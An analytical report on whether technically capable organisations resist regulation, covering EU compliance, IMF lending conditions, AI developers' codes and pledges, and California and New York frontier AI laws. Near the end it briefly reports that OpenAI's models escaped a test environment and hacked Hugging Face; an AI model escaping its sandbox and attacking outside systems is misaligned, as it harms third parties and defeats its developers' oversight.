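Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, make a stronger objection. Between 2004 and 2018, the number of cases the Commission opened fell by 67% and the number it referred to the Court by 87%. They argue, partly from interviews with about two dozen insiders, that the Commission's leaders held back on enforcement to keep governments' support for their policy proposals. Börzel takes the fall in cases as a sign of better compliance, but if Kelemen and Pavone are right, it is weak evidence of how governments behaved. Their objection affects the comparison between countries less, because the retreat covered all member states and the studies of 1978 to 1999 end before it began.

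Bias could still affect the comparison. If the Commission was gentler with powerful states, as some researchers suspect, the true effect of power is larger than estimated. The capacity result is more vulnerable to bias. The Commission automatically opens a case when a government fails to report on time that it has written a directive into national law, and an efficient ministry can avoid this by sending the paperwork on time. Börzel cites research in which earlier reporting was associated with less complete and less correct laws, and suggests that some governments report early to buy time. Part of efficient states' good record may therefore reflect symbolic compliance, but these data can't show how much.

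It is also uncertain whether the efficiency index measures ability, because efficiency was so closely correlated with corruption that Börzel and colleagues left corruption out of their analysis. In *Capacity or Culture?*, Featherstone and Cottakis (2019) compared the capacity of state institutions with their autonomy from social pressures such as corruption and clientelism (the trading of favours for political support). They found that autonomy mattered more, both for compliance with EU law and for carrying out EU policies. For example, a ministry may have the expertise to enforce a pollution rule but choose not to because the polluter is a friend of the minister.

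### Ownership and lending conditions

The EU studies also tried to measure something close to ownership, using surveys of whether people thought it acceptable to ignore a law they considered unfair and whether they supported their country's EU membership. Neither measure explained compliance in the expected way, but the surveys covered the general public, not the officials who have to carry out a rule.

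The term "ownership" comes from development lending. In the 1980s, governments that borrowed from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promised economic reforms as a condition of their loans, and many abandoned the reforms once they had the money. Johnson and Wasty (1993), in *Borrower Ownership of Adjustment Programs and the Political Economy of Reform*, rated governments' ownership of reforms in 81 World Bank lending operations. The ratings were based on who had proposed the reforms, whether the responsible officials believed in them, whether leaders had publicly committed to them and whether the government had built support for them. They matched the success or failure of the programme in roughly three-quarters of cases. However, the governments were rated afterwards, when knowing that a programme had worked could have made its government seem more committed.

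In 2002 the IMF made national ownership a principle of its lending guidelines, meaning that officials willingly take responsibility for a programme they believe is achievable and in their country's interest. Its Independent Evaluation Office examined programmes from 1995 to 2004 in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007). Programmes had an average of about 17 structural conditions a year, such as passing a banking law or reforming a tax office, and governments met only about half of them on time. Meeting them was only weakly related to later progress on reform, which is what we would expect if some governments did little more than the conditions required. The evaluators considered ownership necessary for reforms to last, but a finance ministry's commitment, like a factory's, is hard to observe.

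Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, examined whether some borrowers bargained for fewer conditions. Using IMF records from 1992 to 2002, he found that American influence narrowed the conditions for countries that mattered to the United States, but only when they were in enough trouble to seek its help. For ordinary borrowers, IMF staff had broad discretion and adjusted the conditions to local circumstances, including political opposition at home. Countries therefore escaped conditions through American support or domestic opposition, neither of which is a form of technical capacity. A borrower with excellent economists but no strategic importance could expect little relief.

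### Laboratories that oversaw their own safety

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories resemble AI developers more than finance ministries do, because they employ some of the world's leading nuclear scientists and their work can endanger outsiders. Unlike university laboratories, which need outside licences for much of their radioactive material, they have mostly answered to the department that owns them. The department writes the nuclear safety rules for its sites and enforces them on the contractors that run the sites.

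In 1997 the department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, agreed to try outside regulation at three sites. These were Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a storage basin for used nuclear fuel at Savannah River in South Carolina. NRC staff assessed each site as if they were regulating it, but had no power to punish violations.

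The NRC reported the results of the pilots in *External Regulation of Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities* (1999). It concluded that it could oversee such sites largely under its existing rules and that the sites would need few changes. But the department argued from the same pilots that the benefits did not justify the costs, and that questions remained, such as whether the department or its contractors should hold the licences. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson dropped the plan in 1999, and the department continued to oversee itself.

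The pilots suggest that the laboratories were able to comply. The plan failed because the department opposed it. The department would have lost authority, and it had a large say in whether the change went ahead. We would expect this if bargaining power, rather than capacity, drives resistance. But the department may have been right about the costs, since a site that already meets the standards gains little safety from a second regulator. The NRC also had an interest, because it stood to gain a new area of responsibility. The pilots only simulated regulation at three sites, so they can't show how the laboratories would have behaved once violations had consequences.

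### American agencies and AI requirements

Since 2019, federal agencies have had to follow rules about their own use of AI. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how agencies had carried out two presidential orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Using public information, they could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they examined, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published the required inventory of their AI uses.

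These agencies had few ways to contest the orders and little obvious reason to, since publishing an inventory takes only some staff time and places no burden on companies. Lawrence and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign of weak bureaucratic capacity. Agencies may also have given the requirements low priority because they faced no fine for ignoring them. Some may have done the work without publishing it. The study was not designed to test whether agencies with more technical staff did better, so it doesn't show whether a lack of expertise explains the failures.

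In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, with stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements, unless they get a waiver.

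An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency then reports the waiver to the budget office and publishes a summary. A well-staffed agency should find it easier to meet the requirements, but also easier to write a convincing case for a waiver. To tell which of these happened, researchers would need to compare waivers and completed assessments with the number of technical staff at each agency, which no one seems to have done yet.

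There also appears to be no study of how national AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, respond to rules imposed on them. These institutes mainly test other organisations' models, and few outside safety rules are written for them.

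## Which AI developers have accepted the rules

After the EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, every developer of general-purpose AI models had to either sign it or show in another way that it obeys the AI Act. Most of the leading American developers signed, and so did Mistral, the leading European one. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and the leading Chinese developers have not signed.

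This record offers little evidence that capable developers resist rules more than weaker ones do. It is also weak evidence that they resist less, because few weaker developers face the same duties and a signature is a poor guide to conduct.

### Who signed the Code, and why

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright in the EU's AI Act. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken no public position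 on the Code.

Signing has a practical benefit, because the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Kaplan also shared the concerns of about 40 large businesses that had petitioned the EU to pause the rules. He warned that the Code would hold back the development and release of advanced models in Europe.

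Google signed despite having a similar worry. Kroet reports in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, thought the final version was an improvement but still feared that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". Earlier that month, a group representing Google, Meta and others had asked the EU to postpone the Act by at least two years, but it refused. Google and Meta are both rich and technically strong, and they made much the same complaints in public, so neither capacity nor size seems to explain why only one of them signed.

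xAI accepted the chapter written for the most advanced models and turned down the two that apply to every provider. If safety duties had been its main objection, we would expect the reverse.

The list also includes much smaller companies, such as the German start-up Aleph Alpha, but signing may commit them to less. The safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so a company without such a model can sign it without taking on extra safety work. Some small companies have since left the list. An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's page had 28 names. By September, one had joined and eight had gone, none of them a leading developer. The Commission gave no reason, so the eight may have found the Code too demanding, closed down or never provided a model that it covers.

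### What the refusers accepted elsewhere

Despite that refusal, in July 2026 Meta signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, which helps companies meet their duties under Article 50 of the AI Act. Section 1 covers providers of AI systems, who must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Section 2 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems, who must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

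The list that the European Commission (2026) updated in November includes Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI only under Section 1. This suggests that Meta made the usual choice for a model developer and was not avoiding half of the code.

Reinisch (2026), who runs Meta's public policy in Europe, presented Meta's decision to sign as continuing labelling work the company had announced in February 2024. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch also warned that too many labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google had signed four days earlier with a similar warning about complexity.

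The marking code requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video, and providers must offer a tool for detecting their own output, usually free of charge. Complying was probably less work for Meta than starting from nothing, because it already belonged to industry groups that were developing such methods. Refusing the marking code would also have been more trouble than refusing the Code of Practice. A company that refuses the Code of Practice deals mainly with the European Commission. According to the Commission, companies that don't sign the marking code must defend their methods individually before the market surveillance authorities of different member states. Meta could therefore have signed one code and refused the other without changing its general attitude to regulation.

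Other developers were selective too. Amazon and IBM signed the whole Code of Practice, but neither they nor xAI were on the marking list in November 2026. In the United States, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Trump administration's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

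In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They promised to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Chinese developers' absence from the European list is therefore weak evidence that they object to safety commitments in general.

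By the end of July 2026, the marking code had about 190 signatories, about half of them small and recent companies. By November it had 266, including 56 that had signed both sections. A lack of resources doesn't necessarily stop a company from signing. To know whether small companies are more willing to sign than large ones, we would also need to know how many of each fall under Article 50 but didn't sign.

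### Promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors.

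The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Companies that signed early scored higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
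| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

These two patterns are nearly the same, because all six Forum members signed in July 2023 and Inflection was the only other company that did. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. If signing early mattered by itself, Inflection should have scored higher, though one company is weak evidence.

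The scores Wang and colleagues gave don't closely follow company size, though they did not test its effect. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while Anthropic, which is much smaller, came second with 80.0%. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, compared with at least 15 for the others. The high-scoring companies develop frontier models, which is consistent with the idea that technical capacity makes promises easier to keep.

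However, some of the commitments fit frontier developers better than other companies. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models. Frontier developers also tend to publish long technical reports about their models, which earns them credit in a study that rewards published evidence.

The study measures disclosure much more than conduct. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some of them may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. (The paper gives the average on this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The individual companies' scores imply 17%.) Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they were doing.

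Companies could also earn points without doing much. Several received full marks for watermarking audio and images because they had no models that produce either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The scores also cannot show what any company would have done without the promises.

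### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine developers. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also surveyed the developers, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. A developer's overall score is the average of its grades across the six areas, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

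The table below compares those scores with what each developer has signed. The frameworks column refers to a pledge developers made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a plan for managing severe risks.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Marking code | Framework promised in Seoul | Overall score | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Section 1 | Published | 2.66 | B+ | B− |
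| OpenAI | Signed | Section 1 | Published | 2.28 | B− | C |
| Google | Signed | Section 1 | Published | 2.01 | B− | C |
| Meta | Refused | Section 1 | Published | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | Not listed | Not listed | Not published | 0.88 | D | C− |
| Alibaba | Not listed | Not listed | Did not sign | 0.87 | D | C− |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not listed | Published | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed | Did not sign | 0.47 | D− | D− |
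| Mistral | Signed | Section 1 | Not published | 0.33 | D− | F |

Mistral signed the whole Code but came last in the index, behind Meta, which refused to sign and came fourth. This was despite the index counting signing the Code as one of its indicators, which gave Mistral some credit that Meta did not get. A signature therefore appears to be a poor guide to the rest of a developer's safety record, at least as these experts judged it.

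The index grades both disclosure and conduct, and developers can rank differently on the two. Grades for information sharing depend on what developers publish, which pledges they have signed and how they engage with policy. Grades for current harms depend more on conduct, including how models perform on safety tests, what harm they have reportedly caused and whether the developer works with the military. Meta did better than Z.ai and Alibaba on information sharing and worse on current harms.

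Even the evidence on conduct has gaps. The Institute relied mainly on public information, could not verify what companies told it and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but did not publish the results. An index based on public evidence could easily miss or undervalue such work. The indicators also reflect particular views about AI, since one indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence.

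The Seoul pledge offers a small comparison between stronger and weaker developers that made the same promise. Seven of the nine signed it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have published a framework, and Mistral and Z.ai have not. This might mean that less capable developers struggle to keep their promises. But a basic framework needs only a few knowledgeable people, so Mistral and Z.ai may simply have cared less about publishing one. They also face less legal pressure. California requires a framework only from developers above its compute and revenue thresholds, which these two probably don't reach. (Having a framework is also different from having a good one.)

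### Why these comparisons can't settle the question

The main problem is that the strictest rules apply only to developers that are already strong, so there are almost no weak developers under the same rules to compare with OpenAI or Google. Any company that crosses the European or American compute thresholds needs skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power, and the American laws impose their heaviest duties only on those that also have high revenue. Weaker companies may well be neglecting the duties that cover everyone. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the EU's AI Office demanded information from more than 30 providers that had published no summary of their training data, but outsiders don't know who most of those providers are.

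Signatures are also hard to interpret because signing takes so little effort. An insincere developer can have more reason to sign than a sincere one. Suppose following the Code costs a developer €10 million more than complying with the Act in its own way, and signing saves it €6 million in legal work and dealings with regulators. A developer that would carry out every measure loses €4 million by signing. A developer that expects to get away with doing half of them spends only €5 million extra, so it gains €1 million.

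With these invented numbers, only the developer that takes the Code more seriously refuses to sign. Strict enforcement would change this, but the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. Meta may have refused because it would have felt bound by every measure or because it wanted to do less than the Code requires, and the signature record is consistent with both explanations.

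Technical expertise alone doesn't determine whether a developer agrees to the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in full, while Meta and xAI, which are also technically capable, did not. Expertise may still affect whether a developer is able to comply.

The rules on marking AI-generated content may now allow a better test. Article 50 applies to providers of every size, so it covers both strong and weak companies. Systems already on the market in August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. After that, researchers could generate images with systems from large developers and small start-ups, including those that did not sign the code, and check which images carry the required marks. This would measure conduct directly, but only for a duty much easier to meet than preventing catastrophic risks.

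## Bargaining over a rule before it binds

A developer may spend a year or more trying to change a safety law before the law applies to it. California's legislators weakened SB 53 in several ways in September 2025 to satisfy opponents, and New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act after passing it. A company that fully complies with the final law may have resisted it while it was a draft, so compliance records can make influential companies look more cooperative than they were.

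In a standard economic model, what a firm accepts before a rule binds depends much more on how likely a stricter law is than on how much compliance would cost. The history of American AI laws fits the model fairly well, though the public record rarely shows which company asked for which change.

### A voluntary measure under threat

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement while a mandatory law remains possible. The firm accepts if the agreement costs it no more than the expected cost of the law, allowing for the chance that the law never passes. The regulator accepts if the agreement does at least as much good as waiting for the law.

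Suppose a is the amount of safety work a developer does. It costs the developer a²/2 and brings society a benefit of 10a. The benefit minus the cost is greatest at a = 10, so that is what the threatened law would require. At that level the developer would pay 50, and society would gain 50 after subtracting the cost. If the law passes with probability p, the developer accepts any a for which

a²/2 ≤ 50p

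and the regulator accepts any a for which

10a − a²/2 ≥ 50p

If the law has a 25% chance of passing, the developer accepts anything up to 5 and the regulator accepts anything above about 1.3. Both would rather settle anywhere between those figures than wait, and their bargaining skill determines where.

| Situation | Developer's expected cost of the law | Least the regulator accepts | Most the developer accepts |
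|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of the law | 12.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Lobbying cuts the chance to 10% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 25% chance, developer's costs halved | 6.25 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| An accident raises the chance to 64% | 32.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

In this model, lobbying over the threatened law lowers the most the developer will accept from 5 to 3.2. Halving its compliance costs leaves that limit at 5, because the costs of the agreement and the law fall by the same proportion.

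Lower compliance costs reduce the developer's gain from lobbying. Cutting the chance of the law from 25% to 10% saves the developer 7.5 at the original costs and 3.75 if those costs are halved. The capable firm in the earlier example of firms facing fines likewise had less reason to fight.

The outcome also depends on whether legislators know that compliance is cheap. If the developer's costs are half as high, the best level of safety work for society rises from 10 to 20, and a 25% chance of a law at 20 would raise the developer's limit from 5 to 10. A capable developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate its costs, and officials would find this hard to detect because the developer knows more than they do.

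Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of the law as fixed. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the regulator raise it through its own effort, for instance by collecting evidence for legislators. A firm can then weaken the threat of a law by improving its conduct before being asked, since the law would have less to achieve.

Suppose that securing a probability p costs the regulator 100p². The regulator raises p until a further increase would cost more than it is worth, so it stops at 25% if the developer has done nothing. If the developer has already done a = 2, the law would add only 32 to social welfare instead of 50. The regulator then stops at 16%, and the most the developer will accept falls from 5 to about 4.4. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement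 follows it, and better off when legislation is the regulator's only option.

AI developers' early frontier frameworks could have had this effect, but they also gave legislators a model to copy. New York's legislature cited them in the findings that open its law. A published framework also makes it harder for a company to argue that writing one is impossible.

The threat of a law is weaker against a whole industry than against one firm. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) find that agreements generally require more effort when a law is more likely. But when several firms are involved, each may leave the work to the others, which makes an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) find that some firms still have a reason to join even though others benefit without joining.

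The strictness of the threatened law also matters. If the law would require a level L and has probability p of passing, the most the developer will accept is L√p. A law requiring 10 with a 25% chance of passing gives a limit of 5, while a law requiring 6 with an 80% chance gives about 5.4. A modest law that will probably pass can therefore get a developer to accept a higher level than a strict but unlikely one.

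### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier models in California, SB 1047, was strict. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have required developers to prepare safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut the model down completely and hire independent auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen developers, and companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether customers planned to train a model covered by the bill.

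California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on transparency. An Assembly committee strengthened the new bill in July, and legislators narrowed it in September.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
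| Main threshold, besides 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer states whether it has it | Not required |
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

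The maximum fine for a first offence involving a model that cost $500 million in computing to train would have been $50 million under SB 1047, but is $1 million under SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener also dropped developers' liability for harm their models cause.

Newsom's stated objections only partly explain these changes. He complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also focuses on the largest models, and the revenue test narrows it further. An earlier version might have met his concern by letting the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power in September. SB 53 did address Newsom's request for rules based on evidence, by drawing on a report by experts he had appointed after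 the veto.

According to the California State Assembly's September analysis, legislators amended the bill "to address opposition concerns" by dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold and removing the attorney general's power. In testimony published by CalMatters, Wiener said he had worked out the amendments with interested parties, including the governor's administration. The governor could veto this bill too, so opponents who persuaded his staff had a good chance of changing the text.

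Neither source shows which company asked for which change, though the changes themselves offer some clues. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million did nothing for OpenAI, whose revenue was far above both figures, but it spared smaller developers the main duties. Dropping the audits helped every large developer, as did narrowing the rule on stolen model weights. The July version of the bill required a developer to report any unauthorised access to its weights, but the final law requires a report only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe follows. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* lists this among the late changes that weakened the bill, along with the lower fine.

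Some amendments made the bill broader. Legislators lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that defines a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. They also gave developers below the revenue threshold a basic duty to disclose how they handle safety, which the July version had not done.

OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The committee's $100 million revenue threshold had appeared in Anthropic's own proposal for a transparency law. That proposal required companies to publish their safety practices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the proposal omitted the security measures found in every other framework the analysis compared. A company can sincerely support a law it helps to write and still prefer a version that suits its own practices.

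The legislature passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### New York and the EU Code

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California settled on the final text of its own bill. The version New York passed required independent audits and barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk. An earlier draft also protected whistleblowers and covered distilled models, which developers train cheaply on the output of larger ones.

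The final law included none of these provisions, and the maximum fines fell by 90%. CSIS reports that the audit requirement met fierce opposition. The amendments also aligned New York's thresholds with California's and added loss of control over a model to the list of risks. New York kept its stricter deadline for reporting incidents.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once one large state had a law that developers found tolerable, other states moved towards it. Copying California gave New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, a text that had already been through one round of lobbying. But federal pressure may also have pushed her towards California's version, since she signed New York's law in December 2025, the same month that President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws.

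In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act was already law when experts began to draft the Code of Practice, so developers were almost certain to be regulated. How much work the Act's broad duties would involve was still undecided. For example, the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but lets developers do the evaluations themselves.

One of the main disputes over the Code was whether outsiders should evaluate models. Companies objected that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluation but exempts a developer whose model is similar to one already considered safe, or who cannot find a qualified evaluator. CSIS describes this as a somewhat reduced version of the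 drafters' proposal.

The Code therefore kept a form of outside scrutiny that California and New York removed. This fits the model, in which developers concede more when they are nearly certain to be regulated anyway. However, the comparison covers only one Code and two state laws, and a developer that disliked outside evaluation could decline to sign the Code.

### Whether only modest laws pass

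CSIS concludes from this history that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Its analysis covers six state bills up to June 2026. By then, three had passed (in California, New York and Illinois), two were pending (in Michigan and Massachusetts), and only SB 1047 had failed.

SB 1047 is also an awkward example, because both houses of the legislature had passed it before one governor vetoed it. Illinois is a counterexample, because its law requires the yearly independent audits that opponents had removed in California and New York. It also allows penalties against the auditors.

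*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, by Broadband Breakfast (2026), describes the failure of Utah's HB 286, a modest bill that used California's compute and revenue thresholds. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and popular chatbots to have child protection plans. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce it.

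Two other states don't fit the pattern well either, although their laws cover much more than frontier models. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. Colorado passed a strict AI law in 2024. In May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over that law, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on giving notice.

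Another problem with the finding is that legislators often amend a bill until enough opponents give way, so nearly any law that passes will look modest beside its first draft. The sponsors of SB 53 and the RAISE Act made the bills modest so that they would pass, or so that a governor would sign them.

The part about industry practice is better supported, and it matters more for judging developers. If a law mostly requires what the leading developers already do, we can learn little from their compliance about how they would treat a rule that burdened them.

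### Political money and federal pre-emption

Developers and investors also try to influence who writes the rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman (who gave as an individual) and others launched Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national regulation, with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These early sums do not include everything the two sides spent on the November elections. OpenAI and Anthropic are both highly capable developers, so technical capacity doesn't predict which side a company's money or leaders will support.

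Developers stand to gain the most from federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In the threat model, pre-emption would reduce the chance of new laws in every state at once, so it would benefit a developer much more than defeating a single bill.

The industry has not yet won a federal law that overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, by Broadband Breakfast (2026),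 points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

Members of both parties in Congress have tried to trade pre-emption for federal safety rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state legislators also opposed blocking state laws. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, independent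 audits and incident reporting.

The elections of November 2026 changed the terms of this trade. Democrats won majorities in both houses, and an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes.

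This "floor" is worth much less to developers than the original because a company would gain a national minimum but could still face stricter rules in Illinois or any other state. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, by Broadband Breakfast (2026), raises the question of whether the industry would accept a floor at all. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants a single standard for all 50 states. At a panel on 1 December, he said the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He argued that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses and might drive some services out of certain states.

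That cost could be real, but the industry's evidence for it is weak. The CCIA estimates, based on its own assumptions, that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier models, and the leading proposal would leave the stricter ones in place. The Congress that meets in January will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Any law will probably need Trump's agreement, so he too can bargain over the text.

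### Why OpenAI asked for stricter rules

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a public letter to Newsom that August, it warned about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that such complaints looked even weaker once legislators had removed the audits and limited the bill to the biggest companies.

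A year later, in an August 2026 post, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to make the law stricter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. In September it called for mandatory national rules.

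The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI was under pressure. Its request came a month after it discovered that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An incident like this raises the chance of a strict law, and in the threat model a developer will then accept a stricter rule. A developer facing a 25% chance of a law at 10 would reject a rule at a = 6. If an accident raised that chance to 64%, it would accept the rule, even though its costs and its beliefs about safety had not changed. OpenAI was certainly under strong pressure, and California's attorney general later opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company.

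Stricter rules could also hurt OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused costly delays to its research. Now that it has built them, it would spend relatively little extra to comply with a law that requires them, while a competitor without them would have to catch up. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems and might also gain from such rules, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could become a "moat" around established developers.

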